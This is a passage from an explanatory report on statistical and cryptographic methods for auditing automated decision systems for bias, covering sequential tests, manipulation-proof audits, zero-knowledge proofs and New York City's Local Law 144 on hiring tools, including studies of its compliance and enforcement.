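Stopping early also reduced accuracy. On the ACS selection rates, the decision-only test reached the right verdict in 75% of runs, compared with 100% for a test that always used 4,000 cases. On the Adult true positive rates, the figures were 20% and 100%. Nearly all the failures were inconclusive audits, which are less harmful than wrong verdicts. The second comparison was unfair to the sequential test because the fixed test examined all 3,362 eligible people in the data, so it had no sampling error.

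### Tests that allow the auditor to stop at any time

Auditors often work less formally. They try a few cases, look at the results, pursue whatever seems suspicious and stop when they feel sure. This invalidates ordinary significance tests. Given enough cases, an auditor who recalculates after each one and stops as soon as the result looks significant at the 5% level will fail even a system that meets the standard.

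*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a company promises that its system is right at least 90% of the time for every sizeable type of case, and an auditor suspects that it is right only 70% of the time for one type. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78.

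If the system is right exactly 90% of the time, the auditor's money stays the same on average, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most 1 in 20. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore report a failure with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%, no matter when they stopped or how they chose the cases. Four wrong answers in the first nine would be enough, since they would bring the total to about $23.

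Zhou and colleagues simulated a system with a weakness in chemistry and tried several versions on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. The researchers also audited software that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that learned from each result concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were.

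Passing a system is harder than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that an auditor using such a test cannot usefully declare a pass until they have used up a search budget fixed in advance. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor's way of searching found no failure. In the GPQA experiment, auditors who spread their questions evenly across the known subjects and levels often passed the weakened systems.

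### Choosing the most informative cases

An auditor can also save queries by querying only the cases likely to change the estimate. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, train two small models to imitate the audited system. Both must approximately match every answer so far, but one is trained to make the gap between groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap probably lies between these two values. The auditor then queries the cases on which the two models disagree most, retrains them, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

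They measured the gap in ranking accuracy, which is how often a system scores a case that belongs in a category above one that does not. They deliberately biased a hate-speech detector and audited it on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Getting within 0.02 of the true gap took 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652.

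The savings were smaller in a more realistic test, in which GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from short biographies. Reaching the same precision took 340 queries instead of 1,748. For the first 100 to 120 queries, the method did worse than ordinary sampling, probably because the small models imitated a much larger one poorly. The true gaps were only 0.02 to 0.045, so even an estimate within 0.02 could be off by nearly half the gap or more.

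The method needs the correct answer and the group for every case in the pool, and it repeatedly retrains models on expensive processors. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their aim of helping auditors who have little money. The method makes sense when each query is expensive or the company limits how many an auditor can make.

### Many groups and few people

Most of these examples compare two groups, but auditors often have to compare many. Suppose a tool selects 50% of every group, and an auditor examines 100 people from each of ten groups, such as men and women in five racial categories. By chance, the highest selection rate in the sample will average about 58% and the lowest about 42%, giving an impact ratio of about 0.73. A fair tool would therefore fail the four-fifths rule more often than not, compared with about one time in nine if there were only two groups.

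A simple correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm risk by the number of comparisons. If the auditor compares nine groups with a tenth, each comparison is allowed a risk of about 0.6%. The sample needed to detect a gap between 50% and 40% then rises from 385 to about 640 per group, or about 6,400 people across all ten groups.

Some groups will never be that large. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how badly a system would have to treat a small group before an auditor could rule out chance. In a group of 10, the system would have to reject at least 6 people if it rejects 30% of people overall, and at least 9 if it rejects half. If it rejects 90% overall, as a tool that screens applicants for a popular job might, the group would need at least 35 members, and in a group of 35 the system would have to reject everyone.

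The usual formula for an interval is also unreliable for small groups. If a system rejects all 10 members of a group, the formula gives a margin of error of zero for the group's selection rate. For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues instead treat every selection rate as equally plausible at first, then update on the data. After 10 rejections out of 10, the resulting interval for the true rate runs from almost 0% to about 28%.

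One proposal is to judge fairness by whether a gap is statistically significant instead of using a fixed threshold. This protects against false conclusions about small groups, but in large groups even very small gaps become significant. With 100,000 people per group, a gap of half a percentage point would count as a violation. An auditor therefore needs both a tolerance for the size of the gap and a confidence interval around the estimate.

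Leaving out small groups avoids unreliable ratios but can hide serious harm. New York City lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios, according to the law firm Paul Hastings, but the published summary must still give their numbers and rates. JD Supra, a legal publisher, notes that the rule's own example tables include groups as small as four people, where selecting one more person raises the rate by 25 percentage points.

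## What a passed audit says about later decisions

Even an audit with a large sample and a narrow confidence interval describes the system only as it was when the auditor tested it. People who apply six months later will face whatever system the company is using by then. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) treats measuring a fixed model and limiting the model used afterwards as separate goals, and shows that the second can take more queries.

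### Honest reasons for change

A system can stop matching its audit result without anyone being dishonest. Companies retrain their models on recent data, and the new model may approve different people. It may also learn from the effects of the old model's decisions, since a lender sees repayments only from the people it approved. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that such feedback can amplify bias.

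The applicants can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a hiring tool advances 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, regardless of sex. During the audit, half of the men and half of the women are experienced, so the selection rate is 40% for both and the impact ratio is 1. The employer then runs a campaign that attracts many women who are new to the field, so only a quarter of the female applicants are now experienced. The women's selection rate falls to 30% and the impact ratio to 0.75, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

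A new cut-off can have the same effect. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score at least 70, but only 20 men and 12 women score at least 85. If an employer has fewer vacancies and raises its cut-off from 70 to 85, the impact ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.6 with no change to the model.

Deployers can also use the same product in different ways. A vendor's audit may pool many employers, each with its own jobs, applicants and cut-offs, as pymetrics's own audits did by averaging all roles together. Uses of general-purpose models vary even more. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and programmers writing software may rely on the same model, so an overall result may describe neither group's experience.

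### How little the checked answers guarantee

Suppose that after an audit, the company has to keep giving the same answers to the cases that the auditor checked, but nothing restricts its other decisions. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much the demographic parity gap could then grow. They proved that, whichever cases the auditor picks, the possible increase is at least:

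(N − B) / size of the larger group

Here B is the audit budget and N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, namely rejections in the group with the higher selection rate and selections in the other group. Each reversal changes one group's selection rate by 1 divided by that group's size. An auditor who spent the whole budget on these decisions would fix B of them in place. Each of the remaining N − B could still add at least 1 divided by the larger group's size to the gap.

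If two groups each have 5,000 applicants and half of each group is selected, the gap in selection rates is zero. N is 5,000, the sum of 2,500 rejections in one group and 2,500 selections in the other. After 500 checks, the gap could still grow by (5,000 − 500) / 5,000 = 0.9, or 90 percentage points. To limit the possible increase to 5 points, the auditor would have to check 4,750 decisions.

Measuring the gap between groups in the audited model is much easier. If the auditor checks 500 random cases, 250 from each group, the margin of error is about 9 points. But random checks limit later changes even less than the formula suggests, because about half of them fall on decisions that would narrow the gap if reversed.

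| Decisions checked, out of 10,000 | Margin of error for the audited model, random checks | Possible later increase, random checks | Possible later increase, best-aimed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 points | 95 points | 90 points |
| 2,500 | 3 points | 75 points | 50 points |
| 4,750 | 2 points | 53 points | 5 points |
| 9,500 | 0.5 points | 5 points | 0 points |

Targeted checks fix more of the decisions that matter later, but they do not give a fair estimate of the present gap. They also guard against change in only one direction, because a gap could still open in the other group's favour.

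*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model can produce any pattern of answers, no method of choosing cases beats a random sample with the same number of people from each group, because each answer reveals nothing about the others.

### When the type of model limits later changes

Yan and Zhang had introduced the idea of manipulation-proof auditing two years earlier. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen error for every later model that agrees with the recorded answers. They assumed that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses and that the company keeps using that type.

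This knowledge can greatly reduce the number of test cases an auditor needs. Suppose a lender approves everyone above a single income cut-off, which could be any of 1,000 values. An auditor who picks each test case well can rule out half of the remaining values with every answer, so ten answers are enough to identify the cut-off and predict every other decision. Yan and Zhang's best method applies the same principle to more complicated models, but it is too slow to be practical. They also designed a faster version, which still has to train many models of the same type as the company's.

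Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues tested how much the gap could change with different types of model. They trained linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model on data about students, criminal defendants and people in a census, and checked a random tenth of each data set. On the two larger data sets, the gap could change only a little with linear models and simple networks. On the census data, it could change by almost the maximum with some tree-based models. The student data covered only 395 people, so even simple models could fit many different patterns of answers.

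Verma and colleagues also found much smaller changes in practice than their theorem allows. For each audit, they searched for the most biased model that still agreed with the checked answers. With logistic regression (a type of linear model) and data on criminal defendants, the gap could barely grow once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases.

The theorem overstates the ordinary risk because it assumes that the company can choose any pattern of decisions, however unprofitable. A lender with a 90-point gap would approve nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. It would turn away thousands of reliable borrowers and lend to many who could not repay, and anyone comparing approval rates would notice. Few companies would want this, but smaller changes can still matter. Companies also often use the flexible models that past answers constrain least, and a certificate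 for such a model needs evidence beyond those answers.

### Repeat audits and version records

The simplest way to check whether later decisions would still pass is to repeat the audit unannounced. The repeat covers the current model, threshold and applicants, so it can detect honest changes as well as dishonest ones. The auditor should use new cases, because results on the old ones are little evidence of how a flexible model decides others.

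Unannounced audits are unusual at present. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) say that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance. They cite a collaboration between Meta and outside scientists on political polarisation, which drew criticism because Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Such a difference makes the findings less informative about normal use, whatever its cause.

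An auditor can test a public website without warning but cannot easily do the same with a lender that checks every applicant's credit history. A regulator could instead demand recent decisions at short notice. This works only if the company has stored every version of the model, with its threshold and dates of use, and logged which version made each decision. The auditor could then rerun a sample of logged applications on the stored version and check whether the results match the logged decisions. The auditor could also use the records to see what has changed since the last audit, which would help in deciding whether the certificate still applies.

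To identify the audited version, the company can give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code. A matching code proves that a stored file is the audited one, but not that the file was used to make the decisions in the log. Because the company writes the log, the auditor should compare some entries with the decision letters that applicants received.

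Auditors can also examine how a company releases new versions, as the Northeastern team did at pymetrics. If they find that every model must pass a test before release, that finding applies to later models as well, as long as staff follow the procedure.

### Evidence the company cannot foresee

An auditor can check a company's answers on cases whose correct outcomes the auditor has established independently, such as posts that a social media filter should clearly allow. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that this gives no protection against a dishonest company that knows the cases in advance, so a well-known public data set is a poor choice. The auditor's own answers must also be good, or an honest company could look dishonest.

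Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose hiding from the company which cases the auditor checks. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, and the company commits to an answer for each one. The auditor then uses a cryptographic lookup to read only some of the answers, without revealing which. To be confident of passing, the company has to meet the standard across the whole set.

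In calculations based on three data sets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detecting false answers. Each lookup took only between a thousandth of a second and four seconds, depending on the size of the set. But the auditor still needed some cases with independently known answers. In a hate-speech data set where one group made up only 8% of the cases, the chance of detection stayed very low even when the auditor had 50 cases with known answers.

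The auditor can also draw the test cases after the company has fixed which version of its model will be audited. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, suggest generating the cases from a public event that nobody controls, such as a lottery draw. The company evaluates all the cases, and the auditor repeats only a few. If the company overstates its selection rate on these cases by 5 percentage points, at least 5% of its reported answers must be false, and 60 random checks would find a false one about 95% of the time. Verifying a claim about that version therefore takes the auditor much less work, especially when people have to judge each answer. The check does not cover any changes the company makes to the model later.

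### Cryptographic proofs that the model is the same

Zero-knowledge proofs can link the audited model to later decisions. With such a proof, a company can show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. During the audit, the company publishes a fingerprint of its model, which commits the company to that model. For a later decision, it can then prove that this model produced the result from the applicant's data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through an example in which a financial institution proves that its credit-risk scores come from the declared model while keeping the model's parameters secret.

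*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, but producing one is much slower than running the model. The system has to translate every step into arithmetic suited to proofs and account for all the intermediate results.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reduces the computing required by proving only a sample of decisions. Each applicant gives the auditor a sealed record of their application, so the company cannot alter it later. The company answers applicants almost as usual, using about 0.23 seconds of computing for each, and afterwards proves that a random sample of its decisions came from the certified model. The number of proofs needed levels off as the number of decisions grows. The auditor also learns whether the real decisions, as well as those on the original test data, stayed within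 the permitted gap.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses no individual cases. It calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's parameters and summary facts about the population, such as the average difference in income between two groups. The company proves this calculation once, but the limit may be higher than the real gap, and it is valid only while the summary facts remain accurate.

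| What the company proves | Model | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Real decisions came from the certified model and met the fairness limit (Franzese and colleagues) | Logistic regression | 0.005 seconds per decision, on average |
| The same (Franzese and colleagues) | Neural network with 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 seconds per decision, on average |
| The gap cannot exceed a calculated limit (Zhang and colleagues) | Neural network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds, once |
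| A language model processed one text correctly (the system zkLLM, in Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words |

Computing time is therefore a minor obstacle for the simple models that many lenders use. It matters more for language models, but it is falling fast. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it runs on newer hardware. A 13-billion-parameter model reading a 1,000-token résumé would need about six and a half minutes of proving time at zkLLM's rate and 6 to 10 seconds at *Sable*'s rates. *Sable*'s method does not yet keep the model secret, but another new system, FlashProve, does, and it takes a similar amount of time per parameter in use.

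Faster methods give up some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a 7-billion-parameter model. The check examines only one path through the network and reveals the parameters along that path. Special processors can also attest which program they are running, which is fast but requires everyone to trust the manufacturer.

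A proof also covers only what its designers include in it. If it covers the score but not the cut-off, the employer in the earlier example could still raise the cut-off from 70 to 85. The proof cannot show that recruiters used the scores as intended. A valid proof about one set of test data also doesn't guarantee the same result on fresh cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness, at least partly, in six of nine published schemes. Companies have good reasons to replace a model, and each replacement needs a new commitment and probably a new audit.

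### Continuous monitoring

Proving that the model was unchanged would not have helped the women in the earlier hiring example, because the applicants had changed. Someone has to keep measuring the real decisions to notice such a change. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that audits should be continuous monitoring, in which the auditor repeatedly estimates the risk that a deployed system has broken a stated limit.

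Selection rates are the easiest to monitor, since the company knows them as soon as it makes its decisions. Error rates take longer to measure because, for example, a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Monitoring error rates may therefore miss a fault until it has affected many people.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests a fair system every month with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46%, assuming the months are independent. The betting tests described earlier avoid this problem, but the auditor still has to define the standard carefully, since a test of whether the model meets it on average could miss a bad month in an otherwise good year.

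After an alarm, someone has to find the cause. In the hiring example, the monitor would report an impact ratio of 0.75, and someone would have to look at the applicants' experience to explain it. The employer might then change the tool, the cut-off or its recruitment campaign. Vadlamani and colleagues note that companies often have to correct a deployed system too quickly to retrain it fully. The original audit did not cover such a correction, so the auditor needs to test the corrected system too.

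## Requiring audits by law: hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain kinds of hiring software to have it audited for bias every year and to publish the results. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms, so the law gave researchers their first chance to see what companies do when audits are compulsory.

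### What Local Law 144 requires

The duty comes from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mainly enforces consumer law, wrote the detailed rules. An employer that wants to use software to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, has to take four steps:

1. Decide whether the software is an "automated employment decision tool". The term covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, and that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement.
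2. Obtain an audit no more than a year old. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop the tool.
3. Post a summary on the careers section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, each group's size, selection rate and impact ratio, and the number of applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded.
4. Notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

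The auditor compares men with women, seven racial and ethnic categories with one another, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, so a full audit contains 23 impact ratios. Many tools give each applicant a score, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor counts everyone who scored above the median as selected.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its answers to common questions, that an employer may rely on an audit its vendor arranged. But only the employer is responsible if there is no valid audit. The department does not approve auditors. The employer or the vendor chooses and hires the auditor, so these are commissioned audits even though the law calls the auditor independent.

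The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although missing notices count separately and could raise the total.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to reach a particular impact ratio or, according to the department's guidance, to take any action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's sample audit, for an imaginary tool that scores applicants' "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

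The law relies on publicity to change employers' behaviour. Wright and colleagues explain that job seekers are supposed to read the audit results and use them to decide whether to apply, which would give employers a reason to buy fairer tools. Employers with poor results also have to consider that regulators and applicants' lawyers can read them.

### How employers decide whether the law covers them

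Under the department's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other evidence, including a person's judgement.

Two employers can use the same software to give the same applicant the same score, yet the law may require only one of them to get an audit. Suppose the first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decision and gives education and experience 30% each. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than either of the other factors. If the second gives the score 30% and the others 35% each, and never lets the score overrule them, it does not need one.

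An employer may never write down such weights. If software ranks the applicants and a recruiter contacts only those on the first page, the recruiter may believe that a person made the decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips says that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. An employer that concludes the law does not apply to it does not have to report this, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge the conclusion.

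The city council left "substantially assist" undefined, and the department defined it using the three cases. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that industry lobbying influenced the definition.

Wright and colleagues acknowledge that regulators often let companies judge whether a rule applies to them, but think this law gives employers too much freedom. They propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. That would cover some tools that hardly affect decisions, but outsiders could tell which employers needed an audit by finding out what software they used.

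### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job seeker might, on the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes in them. The final results included audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers sampled had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to lower-paid work.

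It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study does not show that. An employer with no visible audit might:

- not use such a tool;
- not know about the law;
- believe that the law does not cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have an audit and be keeping it private;
- have sent its notices to applicants by email or post;
- have posted its documents somewhere the students did not look.

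Only some of these explanations involve a violation, and nobody outside the company can tell which is true. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit. The compliance rate would be 100% if only those 18 used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 employers did. The actual rate can't be calculated from the study because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

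The researchers asked the employers directly, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. One employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover the tool.

Even determined job seekers would struggle to use the published information. The students who failed to find an audit report clicked through 19 pages on average. None of the reports explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants also couldn't compare the software with human recruiters, since no law requires employers to publish how fairly their recruiters treat each group.

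### Why employers might withhold bad results

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but removed it before the Cornell study began, and did not reply when the researchers asked why.

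An employer has a reason to keep a bad audit private. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 complies with Local Law 144 but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues say their data are consistent with employers withholding poor results but cannot prove it. Interviews with auditors make this explanation more plausible but cannot show how often employers withhold results.

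Two changes might reduce the incentive to hide results. The city could set a minimum ratio, so that an employer with a biased tool would have to fix it or stop using it. Or lawmakers could give employers some legal protection for results they publish under the law. That protection would probably produce more honest reports, but it could also make them harder for rejected applicants to use in court.

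### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching websites and copying figures. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so readers could not compare the two. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

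In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the Cornell finding that low ratios were rare, because an audit can contain 23 ratios and is counted if just one is low. A low ratio does not prove that a tool is unfair, since comparing many small groups often produces one by chance. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. Those comparisons involve more and smaller groups, so chance probably explains part of the pattern, but the audits cannot show how much.

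Auditors also calculated impact ratios in different ways. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 under the law's definition, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, mostly because auditors interpreted the rules for choosing the comparison group differently.

### Invented applicants

The rules normally require data from real use of the tool, but allow "test data" when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. An employer that does not ask applicants for their race or sex can qualify for this exception. The department set no standards for test data. It also let the auditor decide what counts as statistically significant. It said it wanted to let good practice develop in a new field.

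About 16% of the reports used test data. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one audit in which the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. With random scores and enough invented applicants, about half of every group will score above the median, so every ratio will be close to 1 however biased the tool is. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

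Some companies nevertheless presented invented data as evidence of fairness. One audit that used only test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green, meaning "clear".

### Pooled employers and the median cut-off

An auditor can combine the records of several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rules do not say how much data an employer must contribute, and the employers need not be hiring for similar jobs.

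Suppose a group of employers receives 9,000 applications, half of them from women, and the tool advances 50% of both sexes. Another employer receives 1,000 applications, half of them from women, and the tool advances 50% of the men but only 30% of the women. That employer's impact ratio is 0.6. In the pooled data, however, the tool advances 2,400 of 5,000 women and 2,500 of 5,000 men, so the employer can post a ratio of 0.96 on its website.

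The Stanford-led study of pymetrics, described earlier, found this problem in real job applications. Averaging across all jobs had hidden low selection rates for Black applicants in some roles. The study did not test compliance with New York's law, but the law allows the same kind of averaging across jobs and employers.

Readers of an audit often cannot tell whose data it uses. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain the same results. The employers may have complied with the rules on pooling data, but an applicant to JetBlue could not tell from the audit how the tool had treated JetBlue's applicants.

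The median cut-off used in the audit can also differ from the cut-off an employer uses to make decisions. In the earlier example of an employer that raised its cut-off from 70 to 85, about half of all applicants scored at least 70, so the law's method would have given a ratio of roughly 0.9. At the employer's actual cut-off of 85, the ratio was 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores and that employers disclose their real cut-offs.

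### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The city does not let auditors infer race or sex from names and addresses. This avoids the errors of such estimates, but auditors then leave out applicants who did not give the information. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those included.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate lies within these limits:

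s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to this group and that the tool rejected them all. The upper limit also puts them all in this group but assumes that they all advanced. The researchers then divided both limits by the most selected group's selection rate, which they left unchanged.

In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advanced. Suppose there were also 30 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 130, or 31%. If they all advanced, it would be 70 / 130, or 54%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives impact ratios of 0.62 and 1.08. The audit would report 0.8 in both cases, although women would be at a serious disadvantage in the first and have a slight advantage in the second.

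Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing people in an audit belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. They therefore also considered the case where the missing people had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones.

| Assumption about the unknown applicants | Women's ratio in the example | Published ratios that could be below 0.8 |
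|---|---|---|
| All belong to the group in question | 0.62 to 1.08 | 70% |
| They have the same mix as the known applicants (15 women and 15 men) | 0.70 to 0.96 | 28% |

The 28% figure rests on a more realistic assumption about who is missing, but its lower limit still assumes that the tool rejected all of them. If the unknown women had advanced at the same rate as the known women, the ratio would not have changed. Both percentages therefore show how many of the reassuring ratios depend on people the auditor did not count, but they do not estimate how many tools break the four-fifths rule.

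An employer usually knows whether an applicant advanced, even if it does not know the applicant's race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish the selection rate for applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and a range for each impact ratio. If the selection rate for these applicants were very different from the rate for everyone else, readers would know to be cautious about the main results.

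### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the system was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had examined the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt say in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out audits under the law and conducted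 all of those in which Gerchick and colleagues noticed duplicate results.

The difference between one and 17 suggests that the department's checks were superficial, although nobody had fully investigated the 17 possible violations. The department made its decisions without using its formal workbook for such reviews or the help available from the city's technology office. It had also taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company on those lists had already published an audit, so the review could not find employers that had ignored the law entirely.

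The department relied on complaints to find those employers. It received only two during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, and found that 75% of their calls never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. The department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who received no notice may not know that the employer used one.

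The commissioner at the time had defended the department by citing the lack of complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. It had therefore concentrated on educating employers. These reasons for a slow start are reasonable, but they also suggest that the council had given a technical job to an agency without the staff to do it.

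In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, review audits more carefully, consult the technology office and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. But it refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

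The department's refusal to look for violations matters most, because so few applicants are in a position to complain. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it. To make missing audits easier to find, Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register each audit with the city before using the tool. The city would then have a complete public archive of audits, although employers that considered themselves exempt would still not appear in it.

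### Signs of tougher enforcement in 2026

The department has since gained staff and a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. The mayor has increased the department's budget, and a new research division will help with complex investigations that rely on data. WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In autumn 2026, Levine said that the city's AI strategy would emphasise enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

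The department may therefore be more willing to look for violations than it was when it replied to the Comptroller. Its new staff also have to deal with personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, which WilmerHale lists among the department's priorities.

A bill introduced in the city council in May 2026 would create an office for AI oversight with its own online complaint form. The office could recommend enforcement and refer cases to other agencies. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would cover tools even when managers play the main role in decisions, and would let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors without waiting for the department to act.

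### The case for the law

Supporters can argue that an imperfect law was better than none. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as a first in the nation and an example of cities and states acting because Congress has not passed comprehensive rules. Most of the evidence against the law also exists because of it. Before 2023, employers had little reason to publish selection rates by race and sex. Researchers found the random scores, missing applicants and duplicate results only because the law made some employers publish their audits.

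One argument against setting a minimum ratio is that a strict limit of 0.8 would fail many fair tools when groups are small. Wright and colleagues accept that any limit would be arbitrary and blunt, but still think one could improve the law. A limit that accounted for sample size would partly answer the objection, but would make the audits harder for job seekers to understand.

Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers examine the software they have bought. An employer that needs an audit has to find out what its software does, measure the results and discuss whether it needs the software. Some employers have decided that they do not need it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that employers were avoiding the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law.

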